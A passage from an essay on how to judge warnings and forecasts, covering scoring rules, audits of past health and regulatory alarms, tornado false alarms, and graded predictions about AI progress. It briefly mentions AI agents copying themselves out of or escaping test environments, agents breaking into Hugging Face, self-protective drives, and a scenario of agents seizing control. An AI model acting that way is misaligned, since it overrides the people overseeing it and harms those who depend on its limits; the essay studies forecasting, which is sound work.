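Denrell and Fang's result holds only if the consensus is roughly right on average, so that most people who depart from it are mistaken. The consensus on AI progress has not been roughly right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-term questions, gave probabilities for future events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts for three standard tests of language models with the scores the models reached. The specialists had given those results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

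Here the people who expected more extreme outcomes were the better forecasters. The logarithmic score would compare the groups by multiplying the three ratios, which gives about 17 to 1 in the specialists' favour. That overstates the evidence, because all three tests measured the same wave of progress. Even so, a reader cannot dismiss a correct bold prediction about AI as a poor forecaster's lucky guess, as one perhaps could with a forecast of inflation.

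Boldness about AI isn't necessarily a sign of skill. In Lerch's simulation, the extremist added 2.5 to everything. If the world had shifted upwards by 2.5, the extremist would have had the perfect record without knowing anything the perfect forecaster did not. People who know which way the consensus leans can also beat it just by leaning the other way. And the three tests measured what models can do, not how companies behave. A bold warning about a company that proves correct could still be a sign of poor judgment, and only the person's other predictions can show whether it is.

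### Tetlock and Taleb on warnings of ruin

All this assumes that a warning is a kind of forecast. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare disasters, thinks the most important warnings are not. His opponent is Philip Tetlock, whose research programme found and trained superforecasters and won a series of forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), which the two wrote together, separated yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the loss can be of any size, and warned that such predictions capture real exposures poorly. They later disagreed sharply about what follows from this.

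By 2022 Taleb and two colleagues were calling superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were designed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, not to measure extreme risks. The organisers had deliberately chosen events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the winning programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals and a control group.

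Tetlock and colleagues argued that accuracy is different from caution, and that greater accuracy lets a society be cautious with fewer false alarms. They drew hypothetical curves, based on results from earlier forecasting tournaments, to show how many false alarms a society must accept to catch a given share of real threats.

| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
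|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The last two columns give the share of harmless cases that would set off an alarm. Someone who fears ruin will choose the bottom row, and Tetlock doesn't object, since the choice depends on how bad a miss would be. But even then, somebody has to decide which alarms to ignore. Otherwise, Tetlock and colleagues write, anyone who can tell a frightening enough story gains a veto over any technology, from modified crops to particle colliders. Rejecting a story as too far-fetched means giving it a low probability, even if nobody writes the number down.

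Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that "warning is not predicting" and that talk of false alarms is out of place in insurance. A homeowner whose house did not burn down this year does not accuse the insurer of raising a false alarm. Their mathematical point is that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out how far losses go beyond a threshold. If P is the probability that a loss exceeds the threshold K, the average loss from such events, counting years without one as zero, is K × P plus a term for that excess.

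For the kind of distribution Taleb and colleagues have in mind, the chance of a loss above K falls in proportion to K raised to the power −α, where a smaller α means a greater share of gigantic losses. The average of the losses that exceed K is α/(α − 1) times K, which is twice K when α is 2 and 11 times K when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and they put α for pandemics well below 1. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people, and both score well, even if one of them had no idea how bad it could get.

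The mathematics is right, and it is a reason not to treat a good tournament score as a qualification for judging catastrophes. But it doesn't show that probabilities are useless. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference, and often it wouldn't. In Tetlock's example, though, a president in the autumn of 2019 raises the estimated chance of a pandemic in the coming year from 1% to 10%, which could easily be enough to make preparing worth the money.

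Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and they concede that nobody knows how fast. They also accept that extreme risks need other measures, such as logarithmic scores and forecasts of the whole range of possible losses.

Whether to score a warning of ruin then depends on what the person said. "We don't know how large this loss could be, and the precaution is a small burden" is an argument about exposure. Readers can judge it immediately by checking how burdensome the precaution is and why the loss is thought to have no upper limit, and a decade without catastrophe does little to refute it. "There is a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030" is a forecast, and whoever makes it should score it publicly. Taleb's argument does not excuse the people who make such a forecast and, when 2030 passes without a catastrophe, claim they only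 meant the argument about exposure.

### Short records and linked predictions

Large differences in skill show up quickly. If each of the 20 incidents really had an independent 30% chance, the blogger would have beaten the auditor only if 13 or more had occurred, which has about a 1 in 800 chance. Small differences take many more forecasts to detect. Aldous simulated contests of 100 questions and found that a forecaster who was typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only 78% of the time.

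Picking the winner from a crowd makes the problem worse. Aldous also simulated tournaments with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score, while a few of the many moderately inaccurate ones happen to err toward what actually occurs. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the winners came from the top more often, though less reliably than one would expect. He also assumed that contestants make mistakes independently, but people who read the same news tend to make similar ones. Still, hundreds of people have made public predictions about AI, and the one with the best record today probably owes it to luck as well as skill.

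Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of each of 20 unrelated disasters at 5%, another puts it at 1%, and none of the disasters happens. That result favours the 1% forecast by only 2.3 to 1.

Keeping a complete record doesn't help much when the predictions depend on one another. Suppose all 20 incidents would follow from a single cause, such as a flaw in software that every developer uses, and there is a 30% chance that the flaw exists. Either all 20 incidents happen or none does. The auditor's 30% is still right for each one, but three times in ten her score over the whole record will be 0.49 and the blogger's will be 0.01. Statisticians can allow for overlapping forecasts, but only with a long series of regular forecasts, which hardly anyone who warns about AI developers has produced.

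### Extinction

Suppose three people say that the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 is 0%, 10% and 90%. Anyone alive in 2031 to score these forecasts will calculate Brier scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.81. The person who said 0% will get the best score whenever someone survives to calculate it, even if the true risk was 10% and humanity was lucky. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, in which checking forecasts only after disasters rewards whoever gave the highest probability.

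Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Researchers have tried two substitutes.

One approach is to score people on nearer events that should be connected with the distant one. A person who expects AI to escape human control could say how likely it is that, by the end of next year, a developer will report an AI agent copying itself to an outside computer. But people who expect no catastrophe may predict the same event. If it has an 80% chance under the pessimist's view and a 60% chance under the optimist's, someone who gave the pessimist a 10% chance of being right should raise that only to about 13% after seeing it happen. The most useful indicators are the events whose likelihood the two sides disagree about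 most, and the two sides have to find them together beforehand.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament attempted this on a large scale. In 2022 it brought together 169 people to argue about extinction and other long-term risks, and also asked them questions that would have answers within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the specialists and the superforecasters were supposed to converge on the long-term risks but did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so those results did not show which group to believe.

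The other substitute, reciprocal scoring, doesn't use the outcome. It scores forecasters on how closely they predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored with a proper score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

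That is good evidence that the method makes people take care, but the method can't correct a mistake that all the skilled forecasters share. In 2022, superforecasters gave low probabilities, such as 9.3% and 7.2%, to results that AI models later reached. Someone scored on matching their view would have done best by giving the same probabilities. The method also discourages people from using private knowledge. An engineer who knows that 300 employees share one password, and that the other forecasters have no idea, would score best by forecasting as if she didn't know either.

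## What happened to warnings about earlier technologies

Most long-range forecasts about AI are too recent to score. Warnings about pesticides, food additives and vaccines are older, and scientists have had time to find out whether many were true. Researchers have reviewed two large collections of these warnings, one to learn what true warnings looked like when people first heard them, and the other to learn how often governments acted on false ones.

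### Mazur's 31 health warnings

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, took 31 health warnings from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless about public controversies over technology. The warnings dated from 1948 to 1971 and covered subjects such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Mazur wanted old cases because scientists had had 30 to 50 years to settle the facts, and their conclusions about many of the warnings had changed since Lawless wrote.

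For each case, Mazur recorded features that people could have noticed at the time, including who raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the press covered it. He also judged whether the hazard had turned out to be real. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, reports that he found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. *Resources* is the magazine of the institute whose press published the book.

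A warning's source was the clearest clue to whether it was true. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than if the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were true about as often as the rest. *Resources* lists no result for the sponsors' biases.

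Both of Mazur's rules would have counted against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned many Americans against DDT. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, one about weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur counts as false, and one about the drug thalidomide, which was true.

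With only 31 cases, a few changed verdicts could alter the result considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that 14 of the warnings came from scientists, 12 of them valid, and 17 came from other people, 6 of them valid. Then 86% of the scientists' warnings and 35% of the others would be valid, a ratio of about 2.4. If later research overturned two of the scientists' valid warnings and confirmed two of the others that had been judged invalid, the figures would be 71% and 47%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

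Mazur decided for himself which warnings had proved valid. He acknowledged that experts can legitimately disagree about a hazard, and that some critics would call any such verdict political. Hindsight could also affect the coding, because someone who knows that a warning came true may find its source more respectable.

Mazur also studied only controversies that had attracted enough attention for Lawless to write about them. A reviewer of his study in the library journal *Choice* pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true". His finding that 58% of warnings were valid therefore applies to famous ones, and may not hold for the many that never reached a newspaper.

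### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's reports *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* are mostly about real dangers. Every case study in the first volume, from 2001, described an early warning that the authorities had failed to act on. While preparing it, the editors asked industry for examples of government precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

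For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A few authors, several of them critics of regulation, supplied most of the list. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and used individual studies only where there were no reviews.

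| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

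The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a disastrous crop disease to return. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause it in people. Regulators were also slow to allow radiation to be used to kill germs in food, although it proved safe for consumers.

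The most costly false alarm began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. By then, about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

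The precaution looks reasonable under the rule that compares its cost with the expected loss. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, so spending $135 million made sense if the chance of another like it was above about 2%. Lawsuits and local spending brought the total to more than $220 million, which would raise the threshold to about 3%, or 6% if the vaccine prevented only half the loss. Counting the vaccine's victims would raise it further. Hansen and Tickner say the decision was not obviously wrong even with hindsight, but they criticise officials for giving too little attention to dissent. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long.

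### Why the audits disagree

Mazur judged 42% of the warnings he studied to be false. Hansen and Tickner started with a list of cases that people had already called false alarms, and agreed with that label in fewer than 5% of them. Much of the difference between these figures comes from what the researchers counted.

Hansen and Tickner studied over-regulation, so they excluded false warnings that no regulator acted on. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and 10 of the 12 authors withdrew their support for the finding. In the meantime, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so this was not a regulatory false alarm, but it is one of the clearest false alarms on the list for judging people who give warnings.

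The conditions also made it harder to classify a warning as a false alarm than as a real risk. A false alarm required high confidence that there was no harm, whereas evidence of a hazard and of people's exposure to it could be enough to make a risk "real". Proving that something is harmless is very hard. At that point, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". As a result, 32 cases were left unresolved and could still turn out either way. In the other 32 cases, where Hansen and Tickner reached a decision, they found 28 real risks and four false alarms, or one false alarm in eight.

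Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had already published the count of four false alarms in 88. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcoming the idea of checking but objecting that Hansen and colleagues had labelled highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, and a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms.

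The two audits also disagree about the cases they share. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur as a source for calling the alarm false, but Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven as false alarms. For example, they classed mercury in fish as a real risk and called the evidence on the cranberries unsettled. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their criteria so that others could try.

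Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. The agency's editors chose their main cases because harm had followed an ignored warning, so those cases can show how officials ignore good evidence but not how often an ignored warning is right. The list of 88 leaves out any false alarm that nobody wrote about. Comparing the sizes of the two collections therefore can't show how common false alarms are relative to ignored dangers.

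The audit does weaken the common complaint about needless panic. Critics of regulation had years to collect their best examples of it, yet on Hansen and Tickner's reading, about a third of those examples were real risks. Even if Cox is right about half of those cases, the critics' list was unreliable.

### What false alarms do to trust

In Aesop's fable, the boy who cried wolf loses his neighbours' trust, and then a wolf comes. Researchers call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect. It concerns whether people act on the next warning, not whether that warning is true.

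Tornado warnings are a good place to look for the effect, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn the result. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, as 76% for 2003, 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005. The rate has since fallen somewhat. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the service's goal is now 71% or less, and that it met its goal for false alarms in 9 of the 12 years to 2022.

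Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, which found that residents were very bad at estimating how often alarms were false. People in areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher, told the magazine that false alarms had made some communities less watchful and others more so.

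The casualty figures are less reassuring. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Because this was not an experiment, some unmeasured difference between the places could explain part of the gap. But casualty figures record what happened to people, while surveys depend on their memory and honesty. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a county's false alarm ratio helps to predict how its residents respond to a warning, even though it does not predict how high they think the ratio is. Repeated false alarms may therefore change people's behaviour even if they don't know how common false alarms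 are.

After a series of deadly tornadoes in the spring of 2011, forecasters seem to have waited for stronger signs before issuing a warning. Bewley and colleagues report that false alarms fell slightly, but more tornadoes arrived without any warning and people had less time to take cover. The casualty study had estimated that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm. If so, trading one for the other would not reduce casualties. The National Weather Service had previously defended its false alarms as "tolerable" in return for earlier and more accurate warnings, but it was citing the opinion of emergency managers and the media, not of the residents who have to decide whether to take shelter.

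The briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and explaining afterwards why a false alarm happened. Someone who warns about an AI developer could do both. But tornado warnings all come from one service, whereas warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another. If a campaigner's prediction of disaster fails, the public may also stop listening to an engineer who has found a shared password. Dismissing the engineer for that reason would be fair only if the engineer had relied on the campaigner's reasoning.

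### The comparison with past technology panics

Many people who doubt the warnings about AI point to earlier fears that research did not support, such as the fears that power lines caused leukaemia, that coffee caused pancreatic cancer and that irradiated food was poisonous. They argue that people would be afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, because it is new, powerful and poorly understood, and that this fear is therefore no reason to expect a disaster.

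The argument is right that fear alone is weak evidence. Suppose the public becomes alarmed about 90% of dangerous technologies and 60% of harmless ones. Alarm is then only 1.5 times as likely when a new technology is dangerous as when it is harmless. But this applies only to the alarm itself, not to the reasons people give for it. For example, people's mistaken fear of power lines is not evidence about whether an AI agent broke out of its test environment last week.

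The history is also less one-sided than the argument requires. People rightly feared DDT, thalidomide and ozone-depleting chemicals, and Mazur found more true warnings than false ones. Some true warnings later look like panics because governments acted on them and prevented the harm. Mazur's figures do not show that the fear of AI has a 58% chance of being right, however. His cases were mostly about whether particular products or substances made people ill, which scientists could study in animals and patients. There is no comparable group of cases for a warning that future AI will escape human control.

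Other companies are a better comparison than other technologies when judging a warning that a company will neglect safety. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents and other evidence that some manufacturers recruited respected scientists to deny hazards whether or not the hazards were real. That is a reason to check reassurances as carefully as warnings. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because executives at several AI developers say their products could be catastrophic. Some critics suspect those executives of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, which is nearly the opposite of denying hazards.

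### Applying Mazur's features to AI developers

The source of a warning about an AI developer is usually easy to identify, but it often fits none of Mazur's categories. The Future of Life Institute is clearly an advocacy group. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, is neither a typical campaigner nor a scientist reporting a finding. Hubinger is a scientist, but his estimate of the risk of extinction is a personal judgment rather than a research result. Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model were research, but Anthropic also sells the model. A university laboratory that published a security flaw in a developer's system would come closest to Mazur's reliable source.

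Readers can easily see whether a warning stands alone, but this helps little in judging it. The news has been full of alarms about AI since at least 2023, so almost no warning stands alone, and a feature that nearly all warnings share cannot separate the true ones from the false. Publicity is also easy to measure, but on Mazur's evidence the huge audience for Coxon's posts is no reason to believe or doubt them. A warner's employer, shares and funding are often public and may indicate a bias, but Mazur's published results do not show how much less to trust the warning because of it.

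The source of a warning probably mattered in Mazur's cases because scientists tended to speak after they had found something, whereas an official or a campaigner might be passing on a suspicion. If so, the source is useful mainly as a sign of how strong the evidence is. Someone who can read an AI developer's test results or security logs should judge those directly, and use Mazur's rule only when the evidence is secret or too technical to follow.

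## Audits of predictions about AI and the companies building it

A reader who can't follow a developer's test results has to decide whom to trust, and a record of past predictions seems a better guide than a job title. Several people have collected old predictions about AI and checked them against what happened. Most of those predictions were about how fast the technology would improve and how much money it would earn. Very few were about how a developer would behave, so anyone who cites a good record to support a warning about a company is extending it to a different kind of question.

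### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's check of its own tournament is the audit best protected against cherry-picking, because the institute set its 172 questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and could not drop embarrassing ones afterwards. It scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

Specialists and superforecasters both gave low probabilities to the scores that language models later reached. They underestimated AI even more on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, but overestimated progress in climate technology.

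| | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard as early as it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million | 0.01 million |

In every row, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI and climate specialists were presumably different people, so the pattern need not reflect any individual's tendency to expect fast progress.

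Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited such formulas because the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Skill still mattered, since educated members of the public did only about as well as a participant at the third percentile.

The institute then checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with beliefs about long-term catastrophes, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run scores give no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. A modest link may still exist, because with only 38 questions each person's score is partly luck, which would hide it.

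### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covered more forecasters with a looser method. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, chose the forecasts, including some of his own, and graded them himself. Of the five formal predictions he had made on a forecasting panel, three had ranges that contained the result or seemed on course to, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

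One of the two misses was on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people expected, but it scored 94% by September. The other was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before that.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted would take six months typically took six to 18 months.

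The largest errors were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

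"Almost everyone" is too sweeping for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the scores at the end of that year. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about seven points too high on a test of repairing software. These results fit Todd's explanation that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and many forecasts, including his, assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. The error from that assumption is small after one year but grows large by the second.

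### "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness"

Two long pieces about the near future contain enough dated predictions to grade. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI progress in stages. According to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, it culminates in superhuman agents able to seize control from humanity. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, made his correct prediction about chatbots in 2021.

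Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Their overall figure was about 65% in February 2026, and they revised it to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months.

The overall figure depends heavily on how they averaged the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average. They preferred the lower figures, which were less favorable to them. There was also some doubt about what they had predicted. The length of coding task that AI can complete was slightly ahead of a typical curve from their model, but it grew at only 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

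These grades cover only the scenario's first year. The actual warning is the loss of control at the end, which follows from a leap in AI ability that the scenario places in 2027.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. *How did Leopold do* (Harris, 2026) used Claude to check the essay's key claims against evidence from the web, then used Google's Gemini to look for faults in the result. Investment in data centres was ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast, test scores were roughly where he expected, and the government's response was behind.

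A scorecard with the same title as the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), came out that June. Its author, who also used Claude, rated three of eight major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The prediction rated wrong was that open-source models would fade. By June, Chinese models that anyone could download were three to six months behind the best American ones.

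The grade for Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast can depend heavily on the date of the audit. According to Harris, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. The two-year scorecard also did not count the forecast as a success in June. But Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July. If the forecast meant those two companies combined, it was wrong by weeks at most.

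The scorecard's author took two precautions that other graders could copy. The author published in advance what evidence would change each grade, and warned readers that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will tend to favour numbers over strategic claims that may matter more. For example, a prediction that a company will become careless is much harder to grade than a revenue forecast, and so more likely to be left out.

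### AI models as graders

In August 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Luke (2026) asked Claude models how well the early writers on AI safety had foreseen such events. He chose four texts from before 2015: an essay by Yudkowsky, a paper by Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation that included Luke, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Amodei. For each text he asked roughly how accurate or prescient it seemed, and which claims were most clearly false or overconfident. He then told the models to check their findings and correct any problems.

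Luke summarized the verdicts on Yudkowsky's essay and Bostrom's book by saying that both largely understood the problem but largely misjudged what the technology would look like. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would develop certain drives, such as self-protection. Some of these have appeared, though in systems unlike those he expected. Claude's main conclusion about the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

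A writer who was right about the problem deserves more credit if the argument didn't depend on technology that never arrived. Omohundro claimed that the drives would appear in advanced AI of almost any design, so his failure to foresee the actual design counts little against him. A prediction that relied on a particular design would be closer to the engineer's warning about a password, when the thief instead used a bribe.

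The exercise is weak evidence. Luke wrote that he had not vetted the assessments. He set no rule for what counted as a correct prediction, and a model with information about 2026 can easily find passages in a long text from 2006 that seem to predict what happened. He also graded nobody who had dismissed the danger in those years, so the results can't show that the people who worried made better predictions than those who didn't.

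Anthropic, which trains the grader, Claude, is also a party to the dispute. Its chief executive took part in the 2013 conversation, and the company has long argued that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it. Claude's grades might therefore be biased towards the early warnings, but nobody has shown that they were, and rating Yudkowsky the most wrong participant is not obvious favouritism. Luke could test for bias by removing the names and giving the same texts to models from several developers.

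Luu's audit, *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*, suggests which errors vetting would catch. Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions and then checked the posts himself. He thought ChatGPT had misread some of them, usually by finding a failed prediction where he saw none. Accepting its list would have made Zitron's record look worse than it was.

AI models are less likely to misgrade a prediction when the forecaster has already defined success. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help score ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Five covered tasks that the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of completing, such as playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old, and five covered harder tasks with a 20% chance. A grader can still misjudge whether an AI played well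 enough, but can't make up what was predicted, because the forecaster has already specified it.

In the RAND paper *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also say that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge anyone's calibration. They report that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the paper's first draft, and that humans directed the work and checked the facts. People who study AI developers now depend on those developers' products, and Luke left out the safeguard of human checking.

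### Sceptics and executives by the same rule

Luu examined predictions by Ed Zitron, who writes that the AI boom is a bubble. Luu left out predictions that no evidence could refute and found that most of the rest had failed. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose 22% the following year. In the summer of 2024, he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument, also counts that statement against him.

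Luu was fair to Zitron on at least one point. A list on Reddit counted OpenAI's survival as a failed prediction by Zitron. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu gave Zitron no credit for the prediction, because a company losing money has few other choices.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and another prominent sceptic, has a better record. According to a summary, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) compares 2,218 testable claims from his newsletter with the evidence available in March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and did best with specific technical criticisms. However, a claim that today's models make a certain kind of mistake is easier to get right than a dated forecast, so his results aren't comparable with a forecaster's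 score. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Executives' scores depend on how strictly the grader treats deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, checks the "loudest" public predictions against their dates. By August it had settled five and counted one as correct, the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The four misses were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Under Todd's looser rule, which allows a delay of up to a year, company leaders were among the best forecasters.

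A grader can reasonably count a prediction that comes true late as either right or wrong, but has to apply the same rule to executives and sceptics. Luu found that Zitron's defenders often say he is early, not wrong. If an executive's forecast gets an extra year to come true, a sceptic's prediction of a crash should too. Extra time doesn't help Zitron's claim that AI had stopped improving in 2024, because AI kept improving over the next two years.

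Companies also forecast their own business, and Zitron attacked some of these forecasts. He wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job, but Google reached 750 million. He found one of OpenAI's forecasts so egregious that he was surprised it was not a financial crime, but Luu says that OpenAI has met it so far. These successes only partly reflect foresight, because a company has some control over its own figures. Google, for example, could have gained Gemini users by adding Gemini to more of its products.

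OpenAI's pledge of computing power and Anthropic's commitment to pause have held up worse than either company's expectations about the technology, even though companies have much more control over whether they keep a promise than over how the technology develops.

### Whether the record has earned more trust

Matthews thinks these successes should make people take the forecasters more seriously. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time, and was dismayed by how much they talked about AI. He assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. He has "much, much more" trust in the people who predicted transformative AI over a decade ago.

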